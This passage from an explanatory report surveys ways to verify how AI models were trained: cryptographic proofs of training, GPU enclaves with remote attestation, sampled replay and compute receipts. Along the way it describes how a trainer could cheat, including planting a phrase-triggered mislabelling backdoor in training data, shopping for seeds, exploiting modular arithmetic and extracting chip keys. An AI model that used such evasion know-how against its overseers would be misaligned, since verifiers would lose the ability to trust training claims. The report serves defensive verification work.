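Memory is also a constraint. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one LoRA step for a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. The computation fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time.

### Tree models allow a shortcut

A decision tree sorts examples by a series of questions, such as whether an account is more than a year old. XGBoost, a widely used program for data in tables, builds many trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Melissaris and colleagues showed how to prove that a set of trees came from this procedure without proving the procedure's individual steps.

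Their method starts from the finished trees. It runs every training example through each tree to see where it ends up, adds up the errors at each branching point, and checks that no other question would have reduced the errors more. It also checks that each tree's output values match those errors. These checks pass if and only if XGBoost would have built the same trees from the data. Because all the trees are known at the start, the trainer can prove them in parallel. A simpler version for random forests, another kind of tree model, was three to six times faster than the closest earlier system.

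Neural networks have no comparable shortcut. Anyone with the data can check that a split in a tree is correct by confirming that it is the best one available, but a network's weights depend on every step of training.

Numbers that wrap around the prime could let a trainer pass off a bad split as the best one. For example, if the trainer's split has a gain of 3 and an alternative has a gain of 5, the difference of −2 becomes 15 modulo 17 and looks positive. Melissaris and colleagues therefore also require proof that the intermediate values stay within a safe range.

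### Exact proofs and approximate training

Sum-check needs exact whole-number arithmetic, but training normally uses rounded floating-point numbers. A provider can prove a score by converting the finished model to whole numbers once, but to prove training it has to run every step in whole numbers, or the proved weights will differ from the real ones.

The whole numbers also have to represent much finer differences. At the company's learning rate of 0.00001, AdamW moves a typical weight by about 0.00001 per step. With the scale of 1,000 used earlier, that is a hundredth of a unit, which rounds to zero, so the model would never learn. With a suitable scale, the loss of accuracy can be small. The whole-number version of XGBoost stayed within 1% of the usual version's accuracy on all three datasets that Melissaris and colleagues tried.

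Some recent proof systems accept small errors instead. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, use two thresholds. If C(x) is the exact result of a calculation and y is the claimed result, then

the verifier accepts an honest trainer if |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀,

and it rejects with high probability, whatever the trainer does, if |y − C(x)| > Δ,

where Δ is larger than Δ₀. Between the two, the proof guarantees nothing.

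Sum-check is normally sound because a false line meets the true one at only one point. Allowing errors undermines this because the lines are close together near that point, so a tolerant verifier would accept the false line across a whole range of points. The trainer can also shrink its error a little in every round. Das and colleagues credit Bitan and colleagues with solving this problem for sum-check itself, in a paper first released in 2025 and presented at Eurocrypt 2026.

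Das and colleagues extend the result to circuits, calculations built from layers of additions and multiplications. They choose the random numbers from a circle in the complex plane, where they can limit the errors. They set each layer's tolerance by working backwards from the input, so that a large error in the output remains detectable at every later check.

These are theorems about circuits, and applying them to a whole training run looks difficult. The precision that guarantees the result grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and a run of 10,000 steps has an enormous number of them. The honest result also has to be close to the exact one. When Jia and colleagues repeated a whole run for *Proof-of-Learning*, the two honest results were almost as far apart as two unrelated models, so at least one of them must have been far from the exact result. Approximate proofs therefore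 seem better suited to single steps, but a trainer could then exploit the tolerance at each step, as it can when a verifier replays steps with a tolerance.

### The dispute over frontier scale

Most researchers who have looked at the cost consider proofs of training impractical for the largest models. Generating a proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as long as the computation itself, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. Xia and colleagues give a similar ratio for a LoRA step. Liang and colleagues call proofs of the full process "prohibitively expensive at Transformer scale" and prove only the score. Baker and colleagues, writing in 2025 about international agreements, also judged the overhead enormous.

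*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) raises the further objection that these proofs hide the data and the weights but publicly reveal the training procedure, which companies often treat as a trade secret.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that these problems belong to the current designs, not to zero-knowledge proofs as such. They put Baker and colleagues' estimate of the overhead at about 500,000 times the cost of training, which would turn a $100 million run into one costing $50 trillion. Their own estimate for the trainer's overhead is 2–10%. The plan works as follows:

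1. The trainer commits to a private description of the training procedure, the data and the starting weights.
2. During the run, it commits to six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. A device controlled by the auditor records the traffic between the machines, so the trainer can't invent a run that never took place.
3. After the trainer has made these commitments, the auditor picks random steps.
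4. The trainer runs those steps again and proves that randomly chosen values in them are correct and match the commitments.

The proof covers the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic. It splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are all whole numbers, and checks that the GPU rounded correctly. This takes about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. Verifiers normally check matrix multiplication with a quick test that compares random sums of the entries, but rounding makes this test fail. For example, 2.4 and 3.4 round to 2 and 3, which add up to 5, but their exact sum is 5.8, which rounds to 6. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore check individual entries. If 1% of a matrix's entries have been changed, checking 4,605 random entries misses the change with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰.

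They estimate that proving one full step this way for a model with 405 billion parameters would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. Their suggested audit of a 100,000-step run would prove ten full steps and many smaller pieces for a total of $326,000, about a third of a percent of a $100 million budget.

Much of the gap between the two sides comes from what each is trying to prove. At $14,000 a step, proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the price of the training, and would still cover only a sample of the values in each step. The researchers estimate that checking every value would take about 100,000 times as much work. Their plan, which they call "detection-grade, not universal", is closer to a sampled replay, with cryptography to keep the model secret, than to a proof of the whole run. If a trainer tampers with 1% of the steps, an audit of 1,000 random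 steps has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing all the tampered ones. If the trainer tampers with a single step out of 100,000, the same audit has a 1% chance of catching it. Checking 1,000 steps at $14,000 each would cost $14 million, far more than the suggested audit.

The estimates also depend on technology that nobody has demonstrated. Most of the trainer's overhead comes from making GPUs give repeatable results, and the 1.6–8.2% figure for this was measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs. The proving estimates are calculated from an assumed speed that the researchers say may be optimistic. They say nobody has yet proved the gradient calculation of a full language model in real floating-point arithmetic. They aim to test a million-parameter model first, and say that failure there would force them to redesign the plan. The plan doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning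 or models that use only some of their weights for each token, both of which are increasingly important at the frontier. The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months.

Faulty chips could also make an honest trainer fail the audit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run of this size would suffer 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without warning. If the auditor reran a step containing one of these errors, the result would not match the commitments. The researchers say that distinguishing such errors from deliberate tampering is an open problem.

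The pessimists' figures may soon be out of date. Solberg's proofs of a finished model's answers already take only 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answers. If proving a training run took only 50 times the original computation, the message-sorting company would pay roughly $500 to $1,100 for a proof, which might be acceptable for a model used in medicine or lending. At the same ratio, proving a $100 million run would cost $5 billion, so sampling looks unavoidable at that scale for the foreseeable future.

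Plain replay takes less computation than a cryptographic proof, so a verifier that accepts sampling has to decide whether secrecy justifies the extra computation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tentatively proposes replay in isolated facilities as the first choice, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature.

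### What a perfect proof leaves out

Even if proofs of training added no overhead, a dishonest trainer would still have some freedom to cheat. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, treats it as an open question which statements about training are worth proving.

A trainer can give a valid proof even if it chose the data badly or maliciously. For example, a contractor that collects the training messages itself and keeps them secret could mislabel every message that contains a certain phrase, train on them exactly as stated, and still give a valid proof. Additional proofs about the data can reduce this risk. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also proves that every example came from an approved set and that the run respected agreed quotas. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose running a public classifier on a sample of the data and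 proving that it flags less than a stated share. The first method would miss poisoned messages that were already in the approved set, and the second would miss those that the classifier doesn't flag.

The trainer can also try many seeds and prove only the run it likes best. Suppose one honest run in 50 sends a particular customer's complaints to the wrong department. A contractor that wanted this result would need about 50 attempts, or 250 GPU-hours, and could then prove the successful run without falsifying any step. The company can prevent this by choosing the seed itself. If the data, settings, starting weights and seed are all fixed and the arithmetic is exact, only one model can pass.

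A developer that reports on its own training can't choose its seed as credibly. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by proving that the finished model is close to the best possible one, rather than that it came from a particular run. The seed can then have little effect on the result. This works for models such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, where the loss has a single lowest point. Nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network is close to the best possible one.

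Finally, a proof of one run can't show that there were no others. A trainer that makes ten versions and reports the best validation score can honestly prove how that version was trained, but the score will still be too high. Liu and Sharma's rule that an abandoned run counts as a failure helps only with runs that the trainer registers. Limits on computing power have the same problem, because a developer could prove that its declared run stayed below a legal threshold while training a larger model elsewhere. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task that includes accounting for all the chips in known data centres and looking for hidden data centres.

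## Trusted hardware and trusted sites

With current systems, a cryptographic proof of the message-sorting run would take roughly 200 times as much computing as the run itself. Trusted hardware offers a similar assurance and adds little more than 10% to the computing, but the company then has to trust the chip's maker.

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, runs a program in isolation from the rest of the machine. The hardware encrypts the program's memory with keys that the machine's owner doesn't have, so the owner can't read the program's data or change what it does. A procedure called remote attestation lets the hardware show an outsider which program is running.

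### How remote attestation works

Suppose the trainer runs the message-sorting job in an enclave on its own machines. The company and the trainer would proceed as follows:

1. The chip maker builds a private signing key into the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software or firmware on the machine can read the key in its GPUs.
2. When the machine starts, the chip loads only firmware that the maker has signed. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, call this check secure boot.
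3. The hardware measures the software it loads, which means that it calculates a hash.
4. The program in the enclave creates a new pair of keys, one private and one public. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement and the new public key.
5. The company checks the signature with the maker's public key. It then compares the measurement with the value it expects, which it can work out by building the same software from the source code and hashing the result.
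6. If both checks pass, the company uses the enclave's public key to encrypt the customer messages, and only that enclave can decrypt them.
7. After training, the chip signs another report with the hashes of the base model, the training file and the final weights.

The company expects the measurement to be c95d…, the software hash in the trainer's model report. If the trainer has changed the program to stop after 5,000 steps, the measurement will differ and the company can withdraw before it sends any data. If the number of steps is in a separate settings file, the signed report must also include that file's hash. The company should also supply a random number for each report, so that the trainer can't reuse an old one.

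Unlike an ordinary signed statement, attestation shows which program produced a claim. It also keeps the signing key in a chip, whereas *Training Witnesses* keeps it in scrambled software.

### Audits that keep the model and the test secret

Enclaves can also run a test without revealing the provider's weights or the auditor's questions. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), both sides send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the test. The enclave releases only the overall score and a signed report linking it to the hashes of the model, the test program and the test data.

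If the provider of the message-sorting model agreed to this, the company could keep its held-out messages secret and reuse them for the next model, which it can't do with a cryptographic proof of the score. The same method can stop the provider from switching to a cheaper model later. The enclave that answers customers loads the weights only if their hash matches that of the audited weights, and each answer comes with a signed report containing the model's identity and score.

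Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The table includes accuracy on a general-knowledge test.

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
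| No enclave, L40S GPU | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The paper reports that inference in the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary CPU. By its prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives this second figure as 21.7, which is the ratio between the ordinary CPU and the GPU.

Encryption accounts for little of this. The enclave was only 10% slower than an ordinary machine with the same number of cores, but it needed a machine that cost twice as much because the host system uses some of the cores. At the enclave's speed and price, a test on 500 messages of 100 tokens would take seven and a half hours and cost about $2.90. A cryptographic proof of the same score would take up to 3.6 GPU-hours and cost $7 to $16.

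Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the weights to four bits each to fit the enclave's limited memory. This compression probably explains much of the accuracy gap between the enclave and the GPU. An enclave can certify that a compressed model came from a particular full-size one, but not that the two would get the same score.

### Enclaves that include the GPU

Recent GPUs can join an enclave, which removes most of the slowdown from training inside one. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with and without protection on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. Protection slowed training by 11% for a model with about 43 billion parameters and by 13% for one with 41 billion. It slowed the second model by 24% when training used 8-bit arithmetic.

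All of the training overhead came from encrypting the data that the GPUs exchange. Calculations within each GPU ran as fast as before. An overhead of 10–13% would add about half a GPU-hour to the message-sorting job, at a cost of $1 to $3.

For a trained model answering requests, protection reduced performance by about 1–3% in a well-configured system but 30–40% with standard software. The CPU sends the GPU a stream of small commands, and encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each. In one test, protection added 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step that involved about 185 commands. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. NVIDIA measured a performance loss of 1.0–7.5% on its newer B300 GPUs, depending on the load and input length.

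NVIDIA sells these chips, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so independent measurements would be useful. Neither test examined whether the protection can withstand an attack.

Papers differ on whether these enclaves can cover a job on many GPUs, partly because the hardware has changed quickly. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (April 2025) that GPUs did not yet support this. An early NVIDIA driver release for the B200 described a mode with one GPU per enclave. NVIDIA's B200 and B300 machines now support up to eight GPUs with encrypted links between them, and Asad and Grunseid's training runs show that this works.

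NVIDIA also offers an eight-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, for the older H100 and H200. But in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say the H100's encryption hardware covers only its connection to the CPU, and they expect the direct links between GPUs to need their own encryption hardware. A job on H100s would therefore get weaker protection.

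Larger jobs send data between machines, and protection blocks the usual direct route between GPUs in different machines. The data must instead pass through both machines' CPUs, over an encrypted connection that carries about 10 GB per second for each GPU. At that speed, moving the message-sorting model's 16 GB gradient would take 1.6 seconds over one connection or 0.2 seconds over eight, compared with 0.45 seconds for a whole training step on the four H100s. Asad and Grunseid did not measure jobs that span multiple machines.

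NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, extends the protected area to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA says the chips are in full production. According to NVIDIA, then, protected training on dozens of GPUs is possible, but the overhead measurements cover only eight GPUs. A frontier run would still need to connect many racks.

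### A trusted processor that checks an ordinary GPU

Most GPUs already in use can't be part of an enclave. Ge and colleagues therefore leave the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU and let an enclave on the CPU check a random sample of them. They designed the system for differentially private training, which adds random noise to each step so that the finished model reveals little about any one person's data. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company may be tempted to promise the noise but leave it out.

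At each step, the system works as follows:

1. The GPU calculates the gradient and submits it to the enclave.
2. The enclave decides at random, with a probability of 10%, whether to recalculate that gradient. The GPU doesn't learn the decision.
3. The enclave releases the random seed for the noise. The enclave and the GPU add the same noise and update their own copies of the weights.
4. The enclave carries out any check in the background while training continues. It issues a certificate only when every check has passed.

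The trainer can't alter the enclave's copy of the weights.

On small language models such as GPT-2, checking 10% of the steps made training 4.4–14.9% slower. Training entirely on the protected CPU would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU. If the trainer falsifies 50 steps by more than the tolerance allows, the enclave has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one. The chance drops to 34% if the trainer falsifies only the four steps needed to secretly add all 500 validation messages to the message-sorting run.

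Ge and colleagues accept this weakness because their attacks gained little from altering a few steps. With 50 altered steps, the model's score rose by 2.3 points on one task and by less than one point on the others. They tested attacks that aimed for a more accurate model, and they don't claim that other attacks would also fail. Their worst-case calculation shows that a trainer trying to expose one person's data could do far more damage with the same number of steps.

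The method would also be harder to use on larger models. A step of the message-sorting job takes 1.8 GPU-seconds. An enclave would probably take more than nine times as long as an H100, but even at nine times, checking 1,000 of the 10,000 steps would take 4.5 hours, compared with 75 minutes for the training. Checking 100 steps would take 27 minutes and could finish during the run. Ge and colleagues used a single GPU, so they did not test the method with several GPUs sharing a model.

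### What the company still has to trust

All of these methods require trust in the chip maker. If the maker's signing keys leaked, or if it secretly certified a false chip, false reports would look genuine. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, Amazon both supplies the secure hardware and runs the machines, so the enclave protects the auditor and the provider from each other but not from Amazon. They suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers. Anyone faking a score would then have to defeat the security of every maker's hardware, but the model and the test would be less safe, because a flaw in any one enclave could reveal them.

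Attestation shows which program ran, but not whether it contains mistakes or tricks, such as test messages hidden in its code. The company therefore also has to read the code or have an expert read it.

The machine's owner possesses the chip, and if the owner can extract the signing key, they can produce valid reports for runs that never took place. Researchers have published several successful attacks on such hardware. Makers usually respond with a firmware fix, and Schnabl and colleagues note that verifiers can then reject reports from vulnerable versions.

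A contractor is unlikely to take a chip apart to cheat on a $20 job, but a government might do so to hide a large training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against states. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the realistic goal is hardware that shows signs of tampering that inspectors can find, as when they monitor nuclear material.

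### Compute receipts

For the largest runs, the verifier may be a regulator or another state that wants to know how much computation was used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Regulators currently rely on developers' own figures, according to Ansari.

Petrie and colleagues propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Whenever the chip passes on a result, the second processor attaches a signed receipt showing how many operations produced it. If someone opens the case, the device erases its signing key.

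Suppose three groups of chips perform 2 × 10²⁴, 3 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model. The devices add up the receipts to get 9 × 10²⁴, then issue a final receipt showing only that the total is below 10²⁵. The verifier learns that the model is under the threshold but not how the developer trained it.

Adding receipts together can count the same work twice. If group A performs 3 × 10²⁴ operations and sends its result to groups B and C, which each perform another 3 × 10²⁴, the receipts from B and C both show 6 × 10²⁴. Adding them gives 12 × 10²⁴, which is over the threshold, although the real total is 9 × 10²⁴. Each receipt therefore has to record where the operations took place, so that the devices count group A's work only once.

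The receipts could also contain hashes of the training data. But in a large cluster, only some chips handle the training data directly, and O'Gara and colleagues list how to check datasets across such a cluster as an open question. A developer could also hide computation in the data, for instance by training on text that a much larger model had written. Petrie and colleagues think this problem can probably be solved.

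### Re-running work at a site both sides trust

Sampled replay could also work between states, but neither side would let the other copy its model and data. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, where the verifier re-runs part of the declared work. Setting this up would be difficult because both sides would have to trust the building and its computers, and one side may well have made the chips.

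The trusted site could be fairly small. If a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, the site would need about 100 chips of the same kind to re-run 1% of the work in the same time.

The verifier also has to account for the rest of the data centre's time. If the declared work took 6.9 million chip-hours, 300,000 remain. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the operator could have used them for about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, or 4% of the EU threshold. A single data centre couldn't hide a run above the threshold in that time, but two dozen together could. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods for training across many sites will make this problem worse.

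Baker and colleagues suggest estimating how much work the chips actually did by measuring a data centre's power use or intercepting the data that passes between its chips. The devices for this could be added to existing data centres, whereas compute receipts may require new chips. The table shows how close the main parts are to being ready for use, based largely on the assessments by Ansari and by Baker and colleagues.

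| Part | State |
|---|---|
| Enclaves on AI chips | On sale, but perhaps not secure against a state |
| Counters that record a chip's operations | Present in H100s, but designed for debugging and not protected against tampering |
| Tamper-proof metering and compute receipts | Proposed, with no working prototype |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Proposed; someone has to design them or find suitable existing ones |
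| Power sensors that reveal a data centre's workload | Proposed; the analysis poses unsolved problems |
| Data centres that rival states both trust | Proposed, not yet built |
| Whistleblower programmes | Possible now, but of uncertain effectiveness |

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Scher and Thiergart suggest that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology in the meantime. International inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody moves the chips.
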